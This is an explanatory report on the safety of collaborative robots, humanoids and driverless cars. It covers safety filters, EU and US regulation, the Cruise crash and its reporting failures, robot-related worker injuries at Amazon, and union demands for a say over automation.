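Adding a guard can make a robot worse at its job. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, simulated three carriers moving a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze. Before each movement, a filter checks the carriers' three proposed moves together and replaces them with the closest combination that satisfies its safety constraints. The researchers compared carriers with no filter, with the filter and ordinary training, and with the filter and a new training method, SAGE.

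| | Successful runs | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter, ordinary training | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter, SAGE training | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter cut collisions by 98.5%, but with ordinary training the carriers finished fewer runs and dropped the load more than twice as often. One reason is that the learner gets no feedback on the mistakes a strict filter corrects. If the filter limits speed to 1.0, for example, it cuts proposals of 1.3 and 1.5 to the same 1.0, so the learner gets no signal that 1.3 was closer to being acceptable.

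SAGE adds a softer version of the filter during training. With a penalty strength of 4, it would turn 1.3 into 1.06 and 1.5 into 1.10, so training still reflects how far each proposal was over the limit. The strict filter still determines what the robots do. SAGE also adjusts each carrier's learning to fit better with what helps the team. The share of proposals that broke a constraint fell from 24.2% to 14.2%, so about one in seven still needed correcting.

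Success recovered clearly from the 59.3%, but the lead over the unfiltered carriers is small compared with the variation between runs. Some collisions also remained. The filter's guarantee depends on its one-step-ahead prediction and on at least one combination of movements satisfying all the constraints. The dropped loads are also a concern, because if a person is holding one end of a table, a filter that prevents collisions but causes more drops partly replaces one danger with another.

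Each robot's controller is a decision tree, so an engineer can follow the yes-or-no tests that led to a proposal. To explain what the robot did, the engineer also needs to know whether the filter changed the proposal. In physical trials, two humanoid robots and a person carried boards and tables together, with a smallest clearance of about 9 centimetres. This shows that the design can work with real robots, but there were too few trials to estimate a collision rate.

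### What a guard costs

A guard that stops the arm whenever anything comes near also stops it when nobody is in danger. If 20 carts an hour each stop the arm for 15 seconds, the plant loses five minutes of every hour, or about 8% of its output. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German robot installers in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

Making the safety zone smaller doesn't always help. People passing by stop the robot less often, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size therefore depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is new. In one of the two cells, the software used the recordings to recommend reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test, but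 with only two cells and no comparison group, other changes may have contributed.

Even with this result, the researchers could not find a third company to take part. Companies worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. This reluctance reduces output somewhat, but it also makes it harder for a manager under pressure to loosen a guard.

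Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had delayed emergency braking and switched off Volvo's own braking system, which shows what can happen without such an obstacle.

False alarms can also weaken a guard that only warns people. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Warehouse Safety* describes forklift drivers who hear so many irrelevant alarms that they stop reacting urgently. A more selective guard would help, but it would usually need the kind of perception that is hardest to verify.

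### When stopping is dangerous

Most machine safety assumes that a machine is harmless once its power is off, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a light curtain, a safety controller and a wireless link that tells the robot to stop. Engineers can use established methods to assess everything up to the sending of that command.

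In a comparable Siemens design for an ordinary machine, two switches then cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid can't use such switches because it has to keep balancing under the control of its own software, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

Stopping is also slow. The robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, and the whole chain takes up to about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre work cell. If a foot is in the air when the command arrives, the robot has to put it down first, and the robot can topple if it stops too abruptly. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill all 12 times. This is encouraging, but with only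 12 trials, the robot could still fall in as many as about one in five stops, at 95% confidence.

Three of the same researchers, with others, have also trained a network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop without falling, so that the robot can begin stopping in time. This may prevent falls, but it makes part of the guard a learned system, which is hard to verify. Ding and colleagues write that such a network could reduce the risk but doesn't by itself supply the failure rate that certification requires.

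Other systems also lack a simple safe action. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. A sepsis model has no equivalent of stopping, since withholding an alert can leave an infection untreated and sending one for every patient would overwhelm the nurses.

### Should AI ever hold the safety function?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman of Vecna Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, accepts that AI can improve how a robot navigates. But he wants an independent layer with fixed, checkable rules to decide when the robot stops, and that layer must work even when the AI has misread the scene. His comparison of an AI safety system's errors to a chatbot's invented facts is loose, but the missed-detection calculation supports his conclusion for many warehouses. If a laser scanner can detect people reliably and stopping is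 harmless, the main reason to rely on a learned detector is to increase output.

Fixed rules have limits too, as one of Bearman's examples shows. In 2018 a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, and a rule about distance would have made no difference. Bearman proposes assessing the risks of each site before installation, but this helps only with hazards that someone anticipates.

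Some in the industry want to rely more on learned perception. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction* predicts that models that detect people will shape the next generation of warehouse safety. Such models could help, for example, when a raised load completely blocks a forklift driver's forward view.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the learned part is allowed to do. If it can only add stops, a missed person is no worse off than with the scanner alone, and a false alarm only reduces production. For example, a camera could slow a robot for someone behind a shelf whom the scanner can't detect yet. If the learned part can also cancel stops, as the Munich network does when it lets the arm keep moving for a cart, a person it misses loses protection unless another sensor detects them. A system that can cancel stops should have to meet the full performance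 level. Unfortunately, companies save the most money by cancelling stops.

A complete ban on AI in the safety function would be impractical on public roads. A fixed rule can make a car brake for any solid object in its path, and every driverless car should probably have one. But a car braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 1.9 seconds to stop from 30 miles per hour, and a pedestrian can walk 3 metres in that time. A rule like the one for robot arms would force the car to slow down for almost everyone on a city pavement. To drive at a normal speed, the car has to predict who is about to step into the road, and no simple guard can check that prediction. The car's safety therefore has to rest on testing and, once it is in service, on its crash record.

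## Who decides that a system is ready, and on what proof?

Who decides depends on the country and the machine. Under US federal law, the carmaker decides whether its driving software is ready for the road. From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a learned safety component for machines in the European Union will need an outside body to agree that the component is ready. In Britain, the government will have to authorise each type of self-driving car and will be able to withdraw the authorisation. Permission that a regulator can withdraw suits learned systems best, because some of their faults appear only in use. But it works only if the regulator has a standard to judge by and gets honest information from the company.

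### The maker, an outside body or a regulator

The best argument for letting makers certify their own products is that they know those products best. The EU gives this reason for leaving the assessment of most machines to their manufacturers. Self-certification is also quick and cheap, which matters in an industry where about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized. Its weakness is that the maker profits from a favourable result. It works best when a detailed standard specifies what to test, because an inspector can then repeat the test.

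An outside body has less reason than the maker to overlook a fault. EU rules bar such bodies from designing, selling or using the machines they assess, and from tying their assessors' pay to the results. But the maker chooses the body and pays its fee, so a strict body may lose customers.

A regulator can start with a limited permission, add conditions, and withdraw it if the safety record turns bad. This takes time and expert staff, and one well-publicised crash may put the regulator under pressure to overreact.

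### What Europe will ask of a learned safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and does not cover ordinary road vehicles. Most makers will still assess their own machines, but the Regulation has two lists of exceptions.

The stricter list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Their makers must have them assessed by a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. The body can examine the design before production, approve the maker's quality system, or check a single machine. If the learned system is built into a machine, only that system needs the outside assessment.

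The second list includes devices that detect people, such as light curtains. Makers may certify these devices without a notified body if they follow a harmonised standard that covers all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

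Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy must also meet three special requirements:

- **Limits:** the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- **Records:** it must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- **Correction:** it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

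These requirements would help only partly with the robot arm and its camera network. If the network misses a crouching worker and the arm hits him within its normal reach, the arm has stayed inside its task and movement space. The records could show that the network detected nobody, but the Regulation doesn't specify whether they must include the camera images. The records are also meant only for national authorities that give reasons for asking, so this rule gives the injured worker no right to see them. An engineer could correct the fault by retraining the network, but would have to check that the new version had not started missing other people.

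A more general rule is that errors in a machine's control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. No learned detector could fully meet this rule, since every detector eventually misses someone. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. The notified body must then judge whether the maker has come close enough, and the Regulation sets no permitted failure rate.

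### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

Because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", makers disagree about whether a network whose parameters are fixed before installation needs outside assessment.

The narrow reading, that it doesn't, follows the ordinary meaning of the words. It also has some support in the preamble, where the European Union exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving", since a frozen network can no longer learn. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which fits the light curtain's fixed rule much better than a network whose behaviour came from data.

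Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for a broad reading, in which a system counts if it gained its flexible behaviour through training, even if it never learns again. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this reading, but good arguments support it. The preamble justifies outside assessment partly by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and both remain after a network stops learning. The Regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could be dangerous, even while it is learning. Few safety components could therefore keep learning in use, so the narrow reading would cover almost none of them. The broad reading seems better, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

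How much this matters depends on how the maker sells the network.

| How the maker sells the camera network | If frozen networks count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate safety component | A notified body assesses it | A notified body assesses it, unless a harmonised standard covers it and the maker follows that standard |
| Built into the maker's own robot | A notified body assesses the network | The maker assesses it alone |

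For a separate component, the two readings currently lead to much the same result, because there is no harmonised standard for AI under the Machinery Regulation. For a built-in network, the result depends on the reading. Ordinary industrial robots are on neither list, and the Regulation uses "safety component" only for parts sold separately, so on the narrow reading the company that trained the network would be the only one to judge it.

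The European Commission is preparing a guide that should help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on subjects such as vibration and cybersecurity, but none on AI safety functions. The experts drafting the Commission's guide had not yet fully approved the text on AI. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes a "wide variety of positions" on the subject in April. The Commission plans to publish the whole guide by the end of 2026, which would leave makers only weeks to act on it. The guide won't be legally binding, so a maker could still challenge its interpretation in court.

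### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Learned safety systems in machines were also going to fall under the EU's AI Act, a general law that puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI. These duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, allowing for human oversight and reporting serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU changed these plans with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

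The Omnibus delays the duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU says the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have faced higher costs than expected. Makers can also keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the new duties, as long as they don't significantly change its design. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, so a private hospital could buy a sepsis model in 2031 that had never met the duties because it first went on sale in July 2028. The exemption spares makers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off major improvements.

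The Omnibus removes the AI Act's direct technical duties for machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date in August 2028. The EU wants to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. Businesses in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation will also apply, had complained about this overlap, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

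Critics can object to both the process and the result. The Commission's original proposal did not change the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission published a supporting analysis but carried out no separate impact assessment. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes the machinery amendment as a late addition that "long remained contentious". EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with risks at work, explains that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Workers will lose about a year of extra protection if the Commission copies the duties faithfully and on time, and the loss will be permanent if it weakens them.

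The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance don't qualify. The EU argues that the old definition was unclear and could have made too many products high-risk.

This gives makers a reason to describe their systems as conveniences. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, point out that carmakers already do this with lane-keeping and "hands-free" driving. They argue that classification should depend on how a system actually affects safety. The new definition partly meets this objection, because it covers any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its maker calls it. If a laser scanner reliably stops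 the robot arm, the maker can argue that a fault in the learned planner endangers nobody, but it couldn't argue this about a camera network that had replaced the scanner.

AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product is on one of the Machinery Regulation's two lists. If frozen networks don't count as self-evolving, one built into a robot would be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements. The UK government expects relatively few machines to be high-risk for now.

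### A check without a standard

The functional safety standard that should fill much of this gap is not ready. It is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its first part contains the requirements, and its third part gives examples of how to apply the specification. In April 2026 the first part was still in development, and the third was a committee draft, an early version on which national standards bodies comment. Engineers will have to use the specification together with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace performance levels.

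After publication, TS 22440 will have the legal effect of a harmonised standard only if European standards bodies adopt it as one and the EU publishes a reference to it. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those written for the AI Act, but delays to those standards were one reason for the Omnibus.

A notified body that receives a camera network in January 2027 will therefore have to work from general legal requirements, standards designed mostly for conventional systems, and the maker's own safety case. Two bodies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same network, and a maker could go to the more lenient one. The EU requires notified bodies to coordinate, which should limit this, but they have no agreed failure rate to apply.

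### Cars in America and Britain

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. No federal standard specifies how well driving software must perform, so a car with ordinary controls can go on the road without federal approval of its software. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. For warning of such defects, it relies mainly on crash reports that companies file under rules it relaxed in June 2025.

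Cars without a steering wheel or pedals usually need an exemption from the standards, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, proposed raising this limit to 90,000 and requiring makers to prepare a safety case. This requirement would be an improvement because it would give NHTSA an argument to question. But with so many more cars on the road, a mistake in that argument could hurt more people before anyone noticed.

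States can add their own rules. California requires separate permits for testing with a human supervisor, testing without one, and offering the cars for public use.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard as well as requiring permission. The government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver. The imaginary town's fleet would fail the standard because it was safer than the average driver but less safe than careful ones.

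The British standard is fairer to careful drivers and the people around them, but harder to test without a record of the miles such drivers cover. Regulators could estimate the crash rate of careful drivers by leaving out crashes that involve alcohol, speeding or phones, but they would also have to estimate and leave out the miles driven in those ways. Or they could test how a car behaves in situations where experts agree on what a careful driver would do, such as passing a parked bus that children might step out from behind. This would be easier to check before launch, but it would cover only the situations tested.

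### Is a public road like a drug trial?

All these systems let companies learn from live use, so people outside the company bear some of the risk. Millar and Heppner compare this with releasing a drug while still testing whether it is safe. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, they write, most people would have considered it grossly irresponsible to do this with a vaccine. Yet companies test their driving software among people who don't know they are part of a test. One of Millar and Heppner's examples is Tesla, which for years has labelled many of its driver-assistance features "beta", the software industry's term for a nearly finished product that still needs testing by many users.

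Millar and Heppner don't ask for randomised trials or for heavy testing before every release. They propose borrowing three principles from medical research:

- **Informed consent:** tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a real chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care:** keep existing safety features working during the test.
- **Adverse event reporting:** report the harm that a system causes, possibly with an agreed limit at which testing stops.

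The standard of care is the principle from medical research that carries over best. Researchers may withhold an established treatment only if the evidence suggests that the new one is at least as good. Uber broke this principle in Tempe when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking. It said it wanted to prevent erratic behaviour, which is a reasonable concern when two systems can brake the same car, but it should then have shown that its own system protected pedestrians at least as well. A factory could follow the principle by testing a camera network while a laser scanner can still stop the robot arm. Engineers could record every case where the two systems gave different results, and remove the scanner only once they had strong evidence that the cameras were as good.

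Consent is much harder to carry over from medicine to road tests. A patient can refuse an experimental drug and receive the usual one, but a pedestrian can't opt out of the cars being tested on her street. A sign on the car would inform her without giving her a choice. Medicine has a similar problem when a trial changes how a whole hospital ward works, and an ethics committee can sometimes waive individual consent if the risk is low enough. The nearest equivalent for roads would be a public body that reviews the test on behalf of the people exposed and can refuse permission. The analogy therefore supports a regulator's permission better than individual consent.

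Testing before release can seem more conclusive than it is. Drug trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Driverless cars need such monitoring even more, because none could qualify if companies had to prove a low death rate before using any public road.

A better parallel is the staged drug trial. A company could start on a closed track, then drive on public roads with an attentive supervisor, then use a few driverless cars, and expand only if the results were good. At each stage, other road users should face no more danger than a careful human driver would pose. Millar and Heppner's argument is strong against a company that skips these stages, as Uber did when it relied on a supervisor it hardly monitored, but much weaker against one that completes them and publishes its results.

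The analogy is too lenient in one respect. A drug keeps the same molecule after approval, but a company may change its driving software every few weeks. Regulators would not let a drug company change the molecule and keep the old approval. Likewise, an update that could change how a car responds to people should need new evidence, even if the company has a good record.

### How Cruise lost its permits

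Reporting protects people only if the reports are complete. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

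Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the full video from the start. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't point it out. The firm did not find that they had meant to deceive the DMV, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

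The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. It then recalled 950 cars to correct their software. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

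The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, without having to show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Under federal law alone, NHTSA would have had to seek a recall over a specific defect, and Cruise could have kept its cars on the road while it contested the recall. It was also reasonable for the DMV to base the suspension partly on what the company had said. Most of the evidence that a driverless car is safe comes from its maker, so a regulator that can't trust the maker's account of one crash has little reason to trust the rest of its evidence.

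The case also shows how much the DMV depended on Cruise for the facts. The DMV knew to ask about the dragging only because another agency had told it. A regulator could avoid this dependence by requiring companies to send it the full recordings automatically after any serious crash. The Machinery Regulation requires factory machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep records of their safety decisions, but an authority still has to know that something happened and ask for the records.

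## What do workers risk, and what say do they have?

Robots have probably made factory work safer. Amazon's robotic warehouses seem to have fewer severe injuries than its older ones, but many more strains. The strains come mostly from the pace and repetition of the work, so better collision avoidance would prevent few of them. Workers have some legal say over new machines, especially in Europe, but these rights suit machines that stay the same after installation, and a software update can change how a robot behaves overnight.

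### Whole shifts beside the machine

Someone who takes two 20-minute robotaxi rides a week spends about 35 hours a year in the car. Someone who works beside the robot arm for 220 eight-hour shifts spends 1,760 hours near it, about 50 times as long. If the arm's protective stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, the limit for performance level d, the chance that it fails during her shifts is:

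1,760 / 1,000,000 = 0.18% a year, or about 5% over 30 years

A failed stop injures a worker only if she gets in the robot arm's way before somebody notices the fault, so her risk of injury is lower than the chance that the stop fails. But she may work among ten such arms, which would raise her risk.

A worker beside a robot arm can't avoid it as easily as a passenger can decline a ride. If it hits her, an investigator can easily find that she was standing in the wrong place. That would make her the "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system she had no part in designing.

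Workers also see the same machine for hundreds of hours and are often the first to notice when it starts to behave differently. If they feel free to speak, a factory has witnesses on every shift, unlike the regulator in the Cruise case.

### Fewer injuries in factories

In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020) combined injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year with data on the spread of industrial robots from 2005 to 2011. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, there were about 16% fewer injuries, and 28% fewer at manufacturing firms. In the published version, Gihleb and colleagues (2022) put the difference at 1.2 injuries a year per 100 workers. They found no significant effect on the most serious injuries, those that kept people off work. In Germany, where they followed the same individuals over time,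 higher exposure was associated with a 25% lower risk of an accident at work.

A Chinese study, summarised by its researchers in VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. Between 2013 and 2019 China's stock of robots grew about sixfold, and accidents fell furthest in the cities whose industries adopted the most robots. The researchers credit robots with most of the national improvement, which seems a lot for a technology concentrated in a few industries. They did check whether robots reduce injuries only by putting people out of work. Job losses explained about 1% of the effect on accidents, while existing jobs becoming safer explained much more.

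Both studies measure exposure by area or industry, so they can't show what happened on a particular factory floor. They mostly concern conventional robots that repeat a programmed movement, often behind a fence. Such robots make work safer by taking over welding, lifting and similar jobs. The studies provide little evidence about robots that share the floor with people and use a trained network to detect them.

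Robots rarely strike and kill workers. Layne (2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. Most of the robots were stationary, and many of the victims were doing maintenance, which requires people to go inside the safety fence. A learned system that lets people and robots share a space all day would expose many more workers to the risk of being struck, so the low count from when robots were fenced off is weak evidence about the danger of such a system.

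### Amazon's disputed figures

Amazon has more than a million robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). In its older warehouses, workers walk the aisles to collect goods. In many of its robotic warehouses, machines bring the shelves to a worker, who stands at a station and picks items from them. She walks and lifts much less, but she also loses the breaks from reaching and grasping that walking gave her.

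Brad Greenwood and two colleagues studied injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon warehouses. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites called the work less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items an hour, and they described burning out or "zoning out".

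Other comparisons of Amazon's robotic and traditional sites seem to contradict each other. OnLabor's *Amazon's approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes figures from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions. Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023) gives Amazon's own figures.

| Who compared the sites | Years | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites |
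|---|---|---|---|
| Union coalition | 2019 | Missed work or light duty | 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Missed work | 18% lower |
| University researchers | 2016–2020 | Missed work | 40% lower |
| University researchers | 2016–2020 | No missed work | 77% higher |

Much of the conflict comes from how each side defines a serious injury. The coalition calls an injury "serious" if the worker misses work or has to move to lighter duties, while the university researchers count light-duty cases as non-severe. Suppose a traditional warehouse has the same injury rates as Amazon's American operations overall in 2020, with 2.6 missed-work injuries and 3.3 light-duty injuries per 100 workers. Applying the researchers' percentages changes these rates to 1.6 and 5.8. The coalition's count of serious injuries therefore rises by a quarter, from 5.9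 to 7.4, even though missed-work injuries fall.

Some of this shift could come from how injuries are recorded. If robotic sites can more easily find lighter tasks for injured workers, the same back injury will count as light duty instead of missed work. In this example, though, that could explain at most 1.0 of the 2.5 extra light-duty injuries.

Amazon's claim that robotic sites had fewer recordable injuries of all kinds in 2022 is harder to reconcile with the university results. The sites may have improved after 2020, or the two groups may differ in size, age or the goods they handle. For the earlier years, the university estimate deserves the most weight because it separates the two kinds of injury and comes from researchers with no stake in selling robots or recruiting union members. But Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so the robots may not explain the whole difference.

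A light-duty injury can also be more serious than the term suggests. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) lists 29,070 such cases at Amazon's American sites in 2024, and about 1.7 million days of restricted work. That total includes some days for people who had also missed work, but the average light-duty case probably still lasted well over a month.

The best evidence that pace causes many of these injuries comes from Amazon itself. As the Strategic Organizing Center recounts, a Senate committee found that Amazon relaxed its production pressure in 2020 to make room for COVID precautions, and injuries fell. But the pandemic also changed many other things, including who came to work. An internal team recommended easing the pressure permanently, but Amazon's leaders mostly rejected this because they did not want to slow production. The coalition also reports that the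 number of serious injuries rose from 770 to 1,032 in the week of Amazon's Prime Day sale in July 2024. People work longer hours that week, so the rate per hour rose by less.

Amazon replies that it is getting safer. Worldwide, its recordable injury rate fell by 43% in the six years to 2025, and its rate of injuries with missed work fell by 70%. It says that robots help by lifting packages and moving heavy carts, and that it focuses mainly on strains and sprains, which make up more than half of its recordable injuries. A company representative told The Nation (2024) that the reporting categories are "subjective". The coalition found a fall of only 10% between 2020 and 2024, but 2020 was an unusually good year, and the fall from 2021 to 2024 was 24%.

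A protective stop at performance level e would prevent almost none of these strains, because a robot can meet that grade and still feed a worker items faster than her shoulder can tolerate. If learned software also sets that speed, it is making a second, ungraded decision about her safety.

### What makes people comfortable beside a robot

In experiments, people mostly respond to a robot's speed, distance and unexpected movements as one would expect. Arai, Kato and Fujita (2010) used skin sensors to measure the strain on people working near a moving arm. Strain rose when the arm moved faster or came closer, and fell when people had notice of its movements. Lasota and Shah (2015) had 20 people place screws alongside a robot that either took its usual path or predicted where they would reach and moved around them. With the second robot, people finished about 6% faster, kept about 15% more distance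 and felt safer. This is encouraging because people felt safer without working more slowly, although the sample was small and an hour in a laboratory is very different from a night shift.

People can feel safe relying on a machine that isn't safe. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it visibly got lost on the way. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 followed the robot to an unfamiliar exit. People who have just watched a machine fail may therefore still rely on it under pressure. An earlier meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues (2011) found that a robot's performance affects people's trust in it more than their personalities do, but this doesn't guarantee that their trust will match its reliability.

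In a newer experiment, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot could learn what makes people uneasy. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how 44 staff of a German research institute sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered in a virtual workshop. They gave a thumbs up or down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could answer whenever they liked, while the other was prompted after every third crate.

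Prompted people gave feedback about nine times each, compared with five for those who chose when to give it, but 93% of the prompted answers were positive, against 78% of the voluntary ones. Voluntary feedback was a much better match for how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts came just as a task finished, which may have put people in a good mood, and the robot always stopped a metre away, so its distance was arguably always "sufficient". The researchers left out four more people who gave no feedback at all, and a factory that relies on workers to speak up would miss people like them.

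Coroiu and colleagues also measured how much control people felt they had, but participants could only rate the robot, not stop it. The experiment doesn't show whether a stop button within reach would reassure people. Their review of 20 studies in which robots learned from human feedback found only one that measured trust and one that measured perceived safety.

These experiments varied how the robot moved, how well it performed or when people could comment, but none varied the evidence that the robot had passed its tests. So they support the claim that acceptance depends on behaviour, but they don't show whether it also matters that the behaviour has been verified. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups of workers identical robots and have one group also watch the weekly stopping test and see its results. If that group were no more willing to work beside the robot, proof would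 matter less to acceptance than engineers tend to hope. Including a robot that fails its test would show whether people then keep away from it.

Surveys of workers cover pace and jobs better than they cover contact with robots. In the Strategic Organizing Center's 2021 online survey of nearly 1,000 Amazon workers, respondents said robots had sped up the work. Gutelius and Pinto (2023), at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers and found that 41% had been injured on the job and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Injured and angry workers are probably more likely to answer surveys like these, so the percentages may be too high. The Pew Research Center's broader survey of 5,273 American workers, published in 2025, found that 52% were worried about how employers will use AI, but it covered AI in general, so that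 figure combines office workers afraid of losing their jobs with warehouse pickers afraid of robots.

### What unions ask for

Transport unions representing 16.6 million workers adopted a set of AI principles in September 2026. *Transport unions adopt global principles*, a statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation, lists the rights they want for workers: to know which systems their employer is introducing, assess the effects, negotiate before deployment and challenge AI-driven decisions. The unions also want humans to keep authority over safety-critical operations. The federation argues that workers are often the first to see when a sensor misreads a driver or a roster pushes a crew past safe limits.

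Demands to know about a system and to assess it are plainly about safety. Negotiation can serve safety or jobs, depending on what the union asks for. The two aims are easiest to confuse in demands for human authority. The Teamsters, who represent many American lorry drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a trained person in every heavy driverless lorry. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023, but the governor vetoed it, saying that existing oversight was enough. Companies object that the requirement would remove much of the reason to automate. The Tempe crash showed why a person who only watches the road is a poor safeguard. A trained person would contribute more to safety by securing the load, checking the brakes and putting out warning triangles after a breakdown. The Teamsters' safety case would be stronger if the bill required those tasks and let companies show that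 they could get them done another way.

Protecting jobs can also protect health. Gihleb and colleagues found that American counties with more exposure to robots had more days of poor mental health and more deaths from drugs and alcohol, with deaths about 7% higher for each standard deviation of exposure. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. These findings are a good argument for retraining and income support, but they don't show that robots are unsafe to work beside.

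The United Auto Workers' contracts with the big Detroit carmakers have long given local branches an unusual right to strike while the contract is in force, over health and safety and over production standards, which include the speed of the work. A branch can therefore challenge both a robot's movements and the pace it sets.

Few other American workers could do that, since only about 6% of those in private companies belong to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, recommends that Congress strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and penalise employers who obstruct one. According to the paper, unions have already won protection against losing jobs to AI and limits on surveillance. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, calls in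 *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for workers' input even earlier, during research and development. Business groups oppose the PRO Act, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as its effect on state laws that ban compulsory union fees.

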